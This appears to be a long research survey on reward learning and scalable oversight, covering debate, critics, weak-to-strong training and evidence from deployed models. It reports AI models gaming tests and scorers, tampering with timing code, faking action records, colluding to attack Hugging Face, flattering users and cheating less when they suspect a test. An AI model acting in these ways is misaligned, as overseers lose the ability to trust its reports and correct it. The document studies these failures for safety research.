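Until recently, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments mostly used small grids with about ten possible reward settings and goals such as collecting lemons. In its own experiment, an assistant helps a person build in Minecraft, where there are about $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant sees what the person builds but not the intended design. The paper's algorithm extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with a network that predicts the person's actions and the reward. It uses those predictions to plan ahead.

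In simulation, this assistant did better than assistants trained by standard reinforcement learning or by imitation. In a study with human players, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings. These results are good evidence that an assistant can plan usefully while very uncertain about a person's goal. Neither experiment tests the off-switch objection, because a misplaced brick does little harm and the player can remove it.

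Assistance games also pose a theoretical problem. The assistant's best behaviour depends on how the person acts, and vice versa, so the two have to settle on compatible strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best pair of strategies is computationally intractable in general, even though both players want the same thing. It describes designing learning algorithms that provably play these games optimally as an open problem, and proposes a method for a subclass in which the players communicate.

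### What safer training costs

Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for whatever developers give up by building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. Many researchers doubt that competing developers will accept this loss, so a method that performs worse may never be used, even if it gives the model good incentives.

How much useful performance these methods sacrifice depends on the quality of the ordinary reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA will earn less measured reward almost by definition. In the coding experiment, the measured reward was misleading and MONA produced better programs. In the loan experiment, MONA gave up only the gains that came from using nationality. When the reward is accurate, however, earning less of it means performing worse. AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because experts did not see its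 value in advance. These methods may therefore sacrifice the most performance in areas such as mathematics, where automatic checks are reliable and ordinary reinforcement learning works best.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the loss comes from the overseer's limited foresight. If approval equals the long-term value of an action under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If approval instead equals the value of letting a particular expert take over after the action, MONA does at least as well as that expert. But both results concern the specified reward and assume perfect approval, which no real overseer could give. Lindner expects collecting approval to cost more than MONA saves in computation.

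Optimising over several steps instead of one can trade some safety for performance. On the camera grid, longer horizons generally improved performance but made cheating more likely. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though even with a lot of noise some horizons gave good performance without cheating. Nobody has measured this trade-off for a realistic language-model agent. Lindner said in 2025 that the team had hoped to produce a realistic demonstration but had not managed to.

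*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that safety methods can also make systems more useful, and its main example is RLHF. It quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that alignment training improved large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. Developers then adopted RLHF because it made their products better.

Critics replied that this does not show safe advanced AI will be as easy to build as dangerous AI. One also suggested that training the models only for helpfulness, not harmlessness, would have made them at least as capable. The comparison with MONA is also weak because users notice at once when RLHF makes a chatbot more helpful, while MONA is meant to prevent cheating that people may never notice, so its benefits are harder to sell.

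However, hidden cheating can have visible effects later. A coding agent might learn to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster, and the resulting faults might appear only after months of use. If a MONA-trained agent wrote code with fewer such faults, a developer would have a commercial reason to switch to MONA. To discover this, someone would have to compare the two methods over a long period instead of fixing each fault as it appeared.

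Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because they thought those systems were too weak and the stakes too low to justify its drawbacks. They advised increasing monitoring first, and using MONA where even rare, well-disguised failures would be unacceptable. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the assumption of low stakes is already weaker. A developer that waits until the need is obvious will also have no practice in the hardest part of the method, which is giving approval that is both safe and useful.

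## Tests of ways to help people judge work they cannot check unaided

MONA, assistance games and fresh comparisons all depend on a person, or a model standing in for one, who can tell good work from bad. On hard tasks, raters may reward work that only looks good, as they did with OpenAI's grasping robot. Researchers call methods that help people judge work they cannot check unaided "scalable oversight".

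### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this problem with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a language model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the other, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which answers came from the model after RLHF.

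For the story questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the team rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which was similar to how the raters checked code. After RLHF, the share of answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers hardly rose.

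| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The students put no less effort into the later programs and spent slightly longer on them, but the programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a student wrote. On the story questions, the model learned to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence.

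#### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the story experiment. The reward models never received the story, so training could reward arguments for sounding right but not for reading the story correctly. The policy received only the beginning of the story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question.

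They repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose, so the original pattern was not due to the missing text alone.

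The original team replied that many developers also cut long inputs, and that withholding the story imitates a rater who has no time to read it. The second point is reasonable, but on that reading the experiment is evidence that RLHF trains persuasion when neither the policy nor the reward model can find the truth. It is weak evidence about how often that happens in well-run training. The problem affects the programming result less, although the software also cut about a third of those prompts. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming training or repeat any of the human tests.

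*RLHS* (2025) studied people using an AI assistant in a simulated marketplace. Their satisfaction with an assistant trained by RLHF dropped significantly once they learned how their choices had turned out. An assistant trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account satisfied users slightly less at first but significantly more in hindsight. Waiting for the consequences is the simplest way to help a rater, but it is no use when the consequences take years to appear or are irreversible.

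### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues called their plan to have trained agents help the rater recursive reward modelling. Suppose a developer wants an agent that writes historical novels. Reading two whole novels for every comparison would take weeks, and few raters know the period. The method would go like this:

1. People train several assistants by ordinary reward modelling on tasks they can judge unaided. One checks historical claims against sources, another summarises the plot and points out contradictions, and a third marks passages where the style slips.
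2. The novel-writing agent produces two drafts, and the assistants report on each.
3. A person reads the reports, looks up a few of the passages they mention, and chooses the better draft.
4. A reward model learns to predict these assisted choices, and reinforcement learning trains the novelist against it.
5. The novelist can then help people judge something harder, such as an agent that edits other authors' novels, and the process repeats.

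The agenda assumes that judging is easier than doing, and this now has to be true at every level. Checking one date is easier than writing a novel, but separate judgements of the novel's facts, plot and style may not show whether it is good, and no assistant in the example judges the whole.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) tested the assumption on eight language models, using a much stronger model's verdicts as the truth. The models answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly, while the stronger model agreed with 88% to 96% of their critiques. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but the stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its critiques. These results support the assumption for short questions with definite answers. However, if nearly all the answers a model criticised were wrong, it could reach high agreement by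 objecting to everything.

Errors may also compound from level to level. If each level preserves 95% of correct judgements and no later level repairs earlier errors, about 77% are correct after five levels and 60% after ten. Optimisation could make this worse, because each new agent can learn to exploit the mistakes of the assistants that help evaluate it.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how well a similar chain would work, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. It based the estimates on four games between models of unequal ability. With a total gap of 400 Elo points, at which the weaker of two chess players would expect to score about one point in eleven, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% when the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden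 in code, and 9.4% in a war game. All four rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger. These rates are extrapolated from fitted curves, but even the highest is far too low for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

### Models that write critiques

Researchers have mostly tested the parts of this scheme separately. The simplest part is a model that points out flaws in an answer before a person rates it. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found many more flaws in summaries when they could see a model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained on code with deliberately inserted bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the experienced contractors OpenAI paid to review code. Trainers preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to ChatGPT's 63% of the time,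 according to The Decoder's *CriticGPT: OpenAI sees AI critics as the key to safe alignment*.

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a critic in its daily work. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that a model reviewed every proposed change to the company's internal code and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. The model did much better when it could see the whole code base rather than only the changed lines. Developers' approval is also a proxy, because it covers the comments the model made and not the bugs it missed. The same model also wrote code for OpenAI, so it may overlook its own mistakes when it reviews that code.

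People's trust in an AI assistant also depends on what it shows them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check factual claims with help from an AI assistant. The help improved accuracy, but people relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. In the novel example, a list of doubtful dates with links to sources would therefore be safer than a report that the history is sound.

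*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that critiques from weaker models improved stronger models' answers on reasoning and alignment tasks, though poor critiques helped less. The critiques apparently helped because they could mention a missing constraint or suggest a better approach without containing the solution.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A single critic may be wrong or misleading, so in 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two models to argue against each other before a judge. They hoped a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one, because the opponent could point to the step that fails and the judge would have to check only that step.

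Early tests gave mixed results. In a 2022 study, short debates did not help people answer reading-comprehension questions. Later studies found clear benefits when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but these benefits may only show that debaters are good at finding quotations. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a lone adviser to persuade the same kind of judge (called consultancy) did not improve accuracy.

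#### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) withheld no information from the judge. A strong model solved a problem, a second copy agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The team compared this with consultancy, in which the judge saw only the solver's output. They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

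Debate raised this score by about 14 to 16 points in three pairs, although in one of them the gain was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. It had no clear effect in the other two. Where it helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution is a worse mistake than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the wrong solution instead of only withholding reward from a right one.

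In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions with little effort before relying on debate.

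#### Debate as a training method

Helping a judge with ordinary answers is easier than helping one while a policy is learning to fool it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case at Google DeepMind. One model played both "Alice", which solved a competition mathematics problem, and "Bob", which criticised the solution. A weaker, frozen model read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and Bob's was the remaining share. The baseline was the same training without Bob.

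The baseline policy soon learned to fool the judge. After 30% of training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy reached a plateau and stayed there. These were the highest accuracies on new problems:

| Training | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
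| Reward from the known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The two-point gain is small and comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs. The plateau matters more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop the baseline run. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, as in standard RLHF, led to reward hacking even faster than the baseline did.

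The critic, Bob, also cheated in early runs by writing long, forceful attacks that persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution, and accuracy collapsed. The team had to limit Bob to 150 words, which may also prevent it from explaining a subtle error. When they made the judge weaker, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, though Alice's replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

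In their post on the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty matters less than it seems, because developers discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. The critic learned to agree with a solution at first and denounce it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising.

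Both can happen because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose a dishonest critic cuts the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 40%, and of wrong ones from 60% to 10%. Correct solutions still earn 0.3 more on average, so training still favours them. But if the critic persuades the judge to reject every solution, they all earn nothing, and the solver has nothing to learn from. Wells and colleagues did only one training run per method, so their results are only suggestive.

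Both projects gave the critic a reason to attack every solution. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that having debaters compete can be worse than having them cooperate, and that small amounts of noise in the judge's verdicts can do disproportionate harm. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements together. This beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones. The best arrangement seems to depend on how much of an argument the judge can check.

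#### People as judges

Few of the recent tests use human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technical subject, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

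This is encouraging, but guessing at random would score 50%, so about half the rise only brought people up to chance. The people who read debates also started ten points below the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. The largest gain came from combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The same debates had inconsistent effects on AI judges. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall may be due to chance. Developers who want to replace human judges with cheaper models therefore cannot assume a debate format that helps people will also help the models.

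### Weak supervisors training stronger models

Critiques and debate are meant to improve the judge. Weak-to-strong training instead leaves the judge's mistakes in the labels and relies on the stronger model to learn something better than what it was taught. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model, which stood in for human supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the stronger model did much better than the weaker one. The usual explanation is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the weak labels only indicate which task to apply it to.

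The standard measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A negative value means the student is worse than its teacher.

Results vary widely between tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), with GPT-2 as the teacher, an established method recovered 61% of the gap on science questions, 27% on common-sense questions and −11% on yes-or-no reading questions. The paper's own method, which relies less on weak labels where the student probably knows the answer, raised these to 65%, 35% and 15%. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues found that the student often did worse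 than its teachers when the test data differed from the training data. This is a serious limitation, because people would most need the method in unfamiliar situations. More weak labels do not necessarily help either, because beyond some point the student starts to copy the teacher's mistakes.

*Trust Functions* (2026) used a network to predict which of the teacher's labels were correct and trained the student only on those. Each student then taught a larger one, and the gains accumulated along the chain. Errors therefore need not compound if a filter removes them at each step, but the filter has to learn from examples with known answers.

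The largest reported improvement came from AI systems working as researchers. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small open models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies could measure their progress automatically, and some found unexpected ways to game the measure. According to the headline of The Decoder's report, the results "vanished in production", so recovering most of the gap between one pair of models is evidently weak evidence about another pair.

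Tests with small models as teachers may make the method look better than it would be with human teachers. A small model's mistakes on quiz questions may have almost no pattern that a large one can detect, which makes them hard to copy. But a capable student can learn to predict consistent human mistakes, like the Atari raters' preference for hitting the ball.

### Why the tests use tasks with known answers

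Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics, code, puzzles or factual questions, because researchers can count wrong verdicts only if they know the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answers out of debate training and used them only to measure the results. A developer who had such answers for a real task could use them as a verifiable reward and would not need a debate.

These results are hard to carry over to work such as open-ended research or judgements about values. A judge can check a false step that a critic points out in a proof, but a critic of a research plan may have only a plausible worry, which the judge may find much harder to tell from an invented one. Kenton and colleagues also found signs that skill at convincing a judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. A trick that works on one question tends to work on many others,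 so a policy could learn to fool its judge on the vaguer parts of its training and then do the same elsewhere.

The DeepMind team also needed the answer key to see that accuracy collapsed unless it limited Bob's length. On a task without known answers, the team would have seen only that the critic kept winning, which could equally mean that the solutions were bad. A developer working on such a task would have to choose the limit using mathematics problems and hope that it also suited the new task.

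Researchers have partial ways around this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth, but as with the gold reward models, errors it shares with the judge would count as successes. Sandwiching gives non-experts AI help with a task that experts can check, then compares their judgements with the experts'. It could cover medical advice or legal drafting, where no program can mark the answers but specialists largely agree. For work that no expert can check, researchers would still have to extrapolate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for supervising agents, says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step scoring for use in real products.

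## What has been seen in deployed systems and in developers' own tests

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers altered, or tasks they designed to go wrong. Models that companies train for their own purposes aren't artificial in this way, but outsiders seldom know which rewards those models received. Recent models have usually been trained on both programmed and learned rewards, so some of the cases below are much better evidence about reward modelling than others.

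### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

The most direct evidence about a learned reward comes from an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, saw by 27 April that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

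OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users haven't rated the new answers a model writes during training, so this signal presumably came from a reward model, a network that predicts ratings.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some invented scores show how this can happen even if the main signal works perfectly:

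| Answer | Main signal | Predicted user rating | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer wins once ratings make up more than a third of the total. OpenAI's account does not give the real weights, and it is an early assessment, not an experimental result. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *RLHS* tested roughly the same remedy in its simulated marketplace.

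OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. But OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just added to the reward, so a model trained on them was likely to do well. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

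The episode is good evidence that biased human approval can distort a major product despite several reward signals and layers of testing. OpenAI reversed the change within days, because flattery is easy to notice once millions of people encounter it. The episode is weak evidence about deliberate deception, since a model can flatter people without any plan.

### Cheating on METR's tasks

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested them on software and AI research tasks. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that altered tests, tampered with scoring code or looked up the answers. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On the research tasks of RE-Bench, it cheated in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as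 often, and on one of those tasks it cheated every time. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program, though the tasks may also have been harder.

In one case, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the clock so that the program seemed to take almost no time. In another case, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything, one of the cheats that Anthropic later used in its training experiment.

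The boat in OpenAI's racing game had no information that its designers wanted it to finish the race, but o3 could often identify what people wanted. METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time, although on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. METR also tried adding instructions to one task, such as to solve it in the intended way or not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times, but the instructions made almost no difference. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

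The true rates are probably higher. METR compared two ways of finding cheats in an older model's runs: reviewing suspiciously high scores, and having another model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, the score review found one other, and the transcript review found two others. If the methods' misses were independent, the usual estimate of the total would be $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$ cases, one more than the five they found. That estimate rests on very few cases, though, and both methods would probably miss a subtle cheat.

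METR's scorers were programs, and o3 earned no reward from them. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat during training on similar tasks and carried the habit over. This evidence therefore applies to learned rewards only by analogy. METR expects a model trained to satisfy a judge would learn to convince it, as the policy in DeepMind's debate experiment did when it had no critic.

In 2025, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the models described their cheating. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). The two sets of tasks are too different to establish a trend, but developers cannot rely on a model to report its own cheating.

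### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a test program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR produced with Redwood Research. Ajeya Cotra, who had devised the Magma and Alex scenario four years earlier, was one of the three investigators.

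About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual cybersecurity filters.

Many of the agents involved had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents with these tasks looked for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. They soon worked out which answers it would accept, but they believed it would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had.

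Redwood Research reports that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% soon took part.

This resembles Cohen's prediction in one important way. When honest success was out of reach, the agents put enormous effort into the process that produced their scores, and used other people's computers as a means to that end. But some of them also ruined their own tasks to gather information that only the others could use, which is odd for an agent that wants to maximise its own reward. Several believed their own chances were already close to nil, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Even so, the sacrifices are easier to explain if, as Turner and Byrnes think, training leaves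 an agent with habits and goals related to reward. OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in some situations.

At least a fifth of the agents that the investigators studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% faked small parts of them. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, never about fooling people. This is only partly reassuring, because people rely on the same records to find out what an agent did.

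The scorer was a program, so the break-in is weak evidence about errors in learned rewards. No one outside OpenAI knows how training contributed to the break-in, and OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave that question out. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so training may have reinforced the habit. Bengio, Metger and Baum's explanation that reward favours undetected violations is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it on these models.

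The investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They saw no sign it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

### A clearer instruction

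*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (October 2026), the study in which one added sentence stopped all seven models from cheating, also used impossible tasks. Each model had to write 20 short programs, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The models were instructed to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but were also told that the task would count as accepted when all the tests passed. Half of the runs included a warning that a human auditor would review every change.

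| Model | Cheated without the audit note | Cheated with the note | Share of cheating runs in which it clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |

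In 97% of the cheating runs, the model's reasoning noted that the test and the specification conflicted, so the cheating was seldom a misunderstanding. In 35%, the reasoning discussed whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Kimi K3 usually broke the specification and then told the user so, while Gemini 3.6 Flash typically added a special case for the bad test and reported that everything passed. The models' statements about shortcuts were a poor predictor of their behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 had each rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas they answered beforehand.

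The audit note made a large difference to Kimi K3's behaviour and a smaller one to GPT-5.6 Sol's. For those two models, this gives some support to the fear that reward-trained agents follow rules mainly when someone is checking. But the planned test, which pooled five models, fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers analysed the models separately only afterwards.

The cheating ended when the researchers added a sentence telling the models that the specification took priority, and that they should leave the bad test failing and explain the conflict. The researchers also told them that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. This may be why the addition worked when METR's instructions to o3 had not. METR had forbidden cheating but left a high score as the goal, whereas the new instruction gave the models an honest way to succeed. The models were also more than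 a year newer than o3, so better training could account for part of the difference.

Such an instruction takes almost no effort to write, but somebody has to foresee the conflict. OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym were clearly told that only the specified weakness counted, and they tried hard to get around that rule. Nobody has reported whether they would have behaved better if they could have passed by showing that their task was impossible.

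### Falling rates of cheating

The newest models cheat much less in tests. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched a public comparison at the start of December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In one of them, an agent had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

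| Model | Average rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. All of Google's Gemini 4 models did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but that comparison is less fair because Flash is Google's line of lighter models.

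Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it hard for developers to train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The exact order of the leading models means little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to explain this way.

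OpenAI also reports that in its own tests of realistic browsing and office work, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls.

These results and the two Claude models' clean record on the contradictory coding tests come from several organisations and quite different tasks, so the improvement is unlikely to be a quirk of one benchmark.

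The cause of the improvement is less clear, because companies have not published enough detail for outsiders to identify it. If most of it came from AI judges that mark down cheating, it would be some of the best evidence yet that learned rewards can make powerful models safer. But we would learn hardly anything about learned rewards from it if developers mainly repaired faulty tests in their training tasks.

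### Whether models behave differently when tested

A low rate of cheating in tests is reassuring only if the model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that this may not be true of Claude Fable 5.2. On a honeypot task, which offered a tempting way to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

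A difference of this size could make tests misleading. Suppose a model cheats on 34% of the tasks it thinks are real work and 7% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects that it is being tested in 95% of tests and 10% of real tasks, testers will measure a cheating rate of about 8%, while users will experience a rate of about 31%.

Another, more innocent explanation is that it was unclear whether the shortcut was acceptable. Saying that the benchmark measures behaviour may have clarified what people want, just as the sentence about priorities did for the models with contradictory tests. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the effect of a line that reveals the test without hinting at its purpose with that of a line that says shortcuts are unwelcome but presents the work as real.

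On peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. In some cases that at first looked like false alarms from the graders, Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its code in ways that hid what the solution did. It also exploited flaws in a task from a public benchmark. These results come from a couple of days' work on a few tasks, and peralice calls them very tentative. The post's title originally described the model as very paranoid, but peralice changed it after a reader's comment raised doubts.

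### Reasoning about how training will change a model

A model that knows it is in training might also consider how its answers will change it. METR warned in 2025 that a misaligned model might cheat in training to preserve its objectives. An honest model could reason similarly. If it believes that one answer is right but that the grader expects another, it might give the expected answer to prevent training from removing its honesty.

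The reasoning would be partly sound, because a model that loses reward for honest answers will tend to become less honest. But training would also reinforce saying something the model did not believe. If Turner is right about how reward works, trying to protect its honesty this way would probably make the model less honest. Any grader that rewards a wrong answer could create this problem, whether the reward is learned or programmed.

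### What could explain better behaviour

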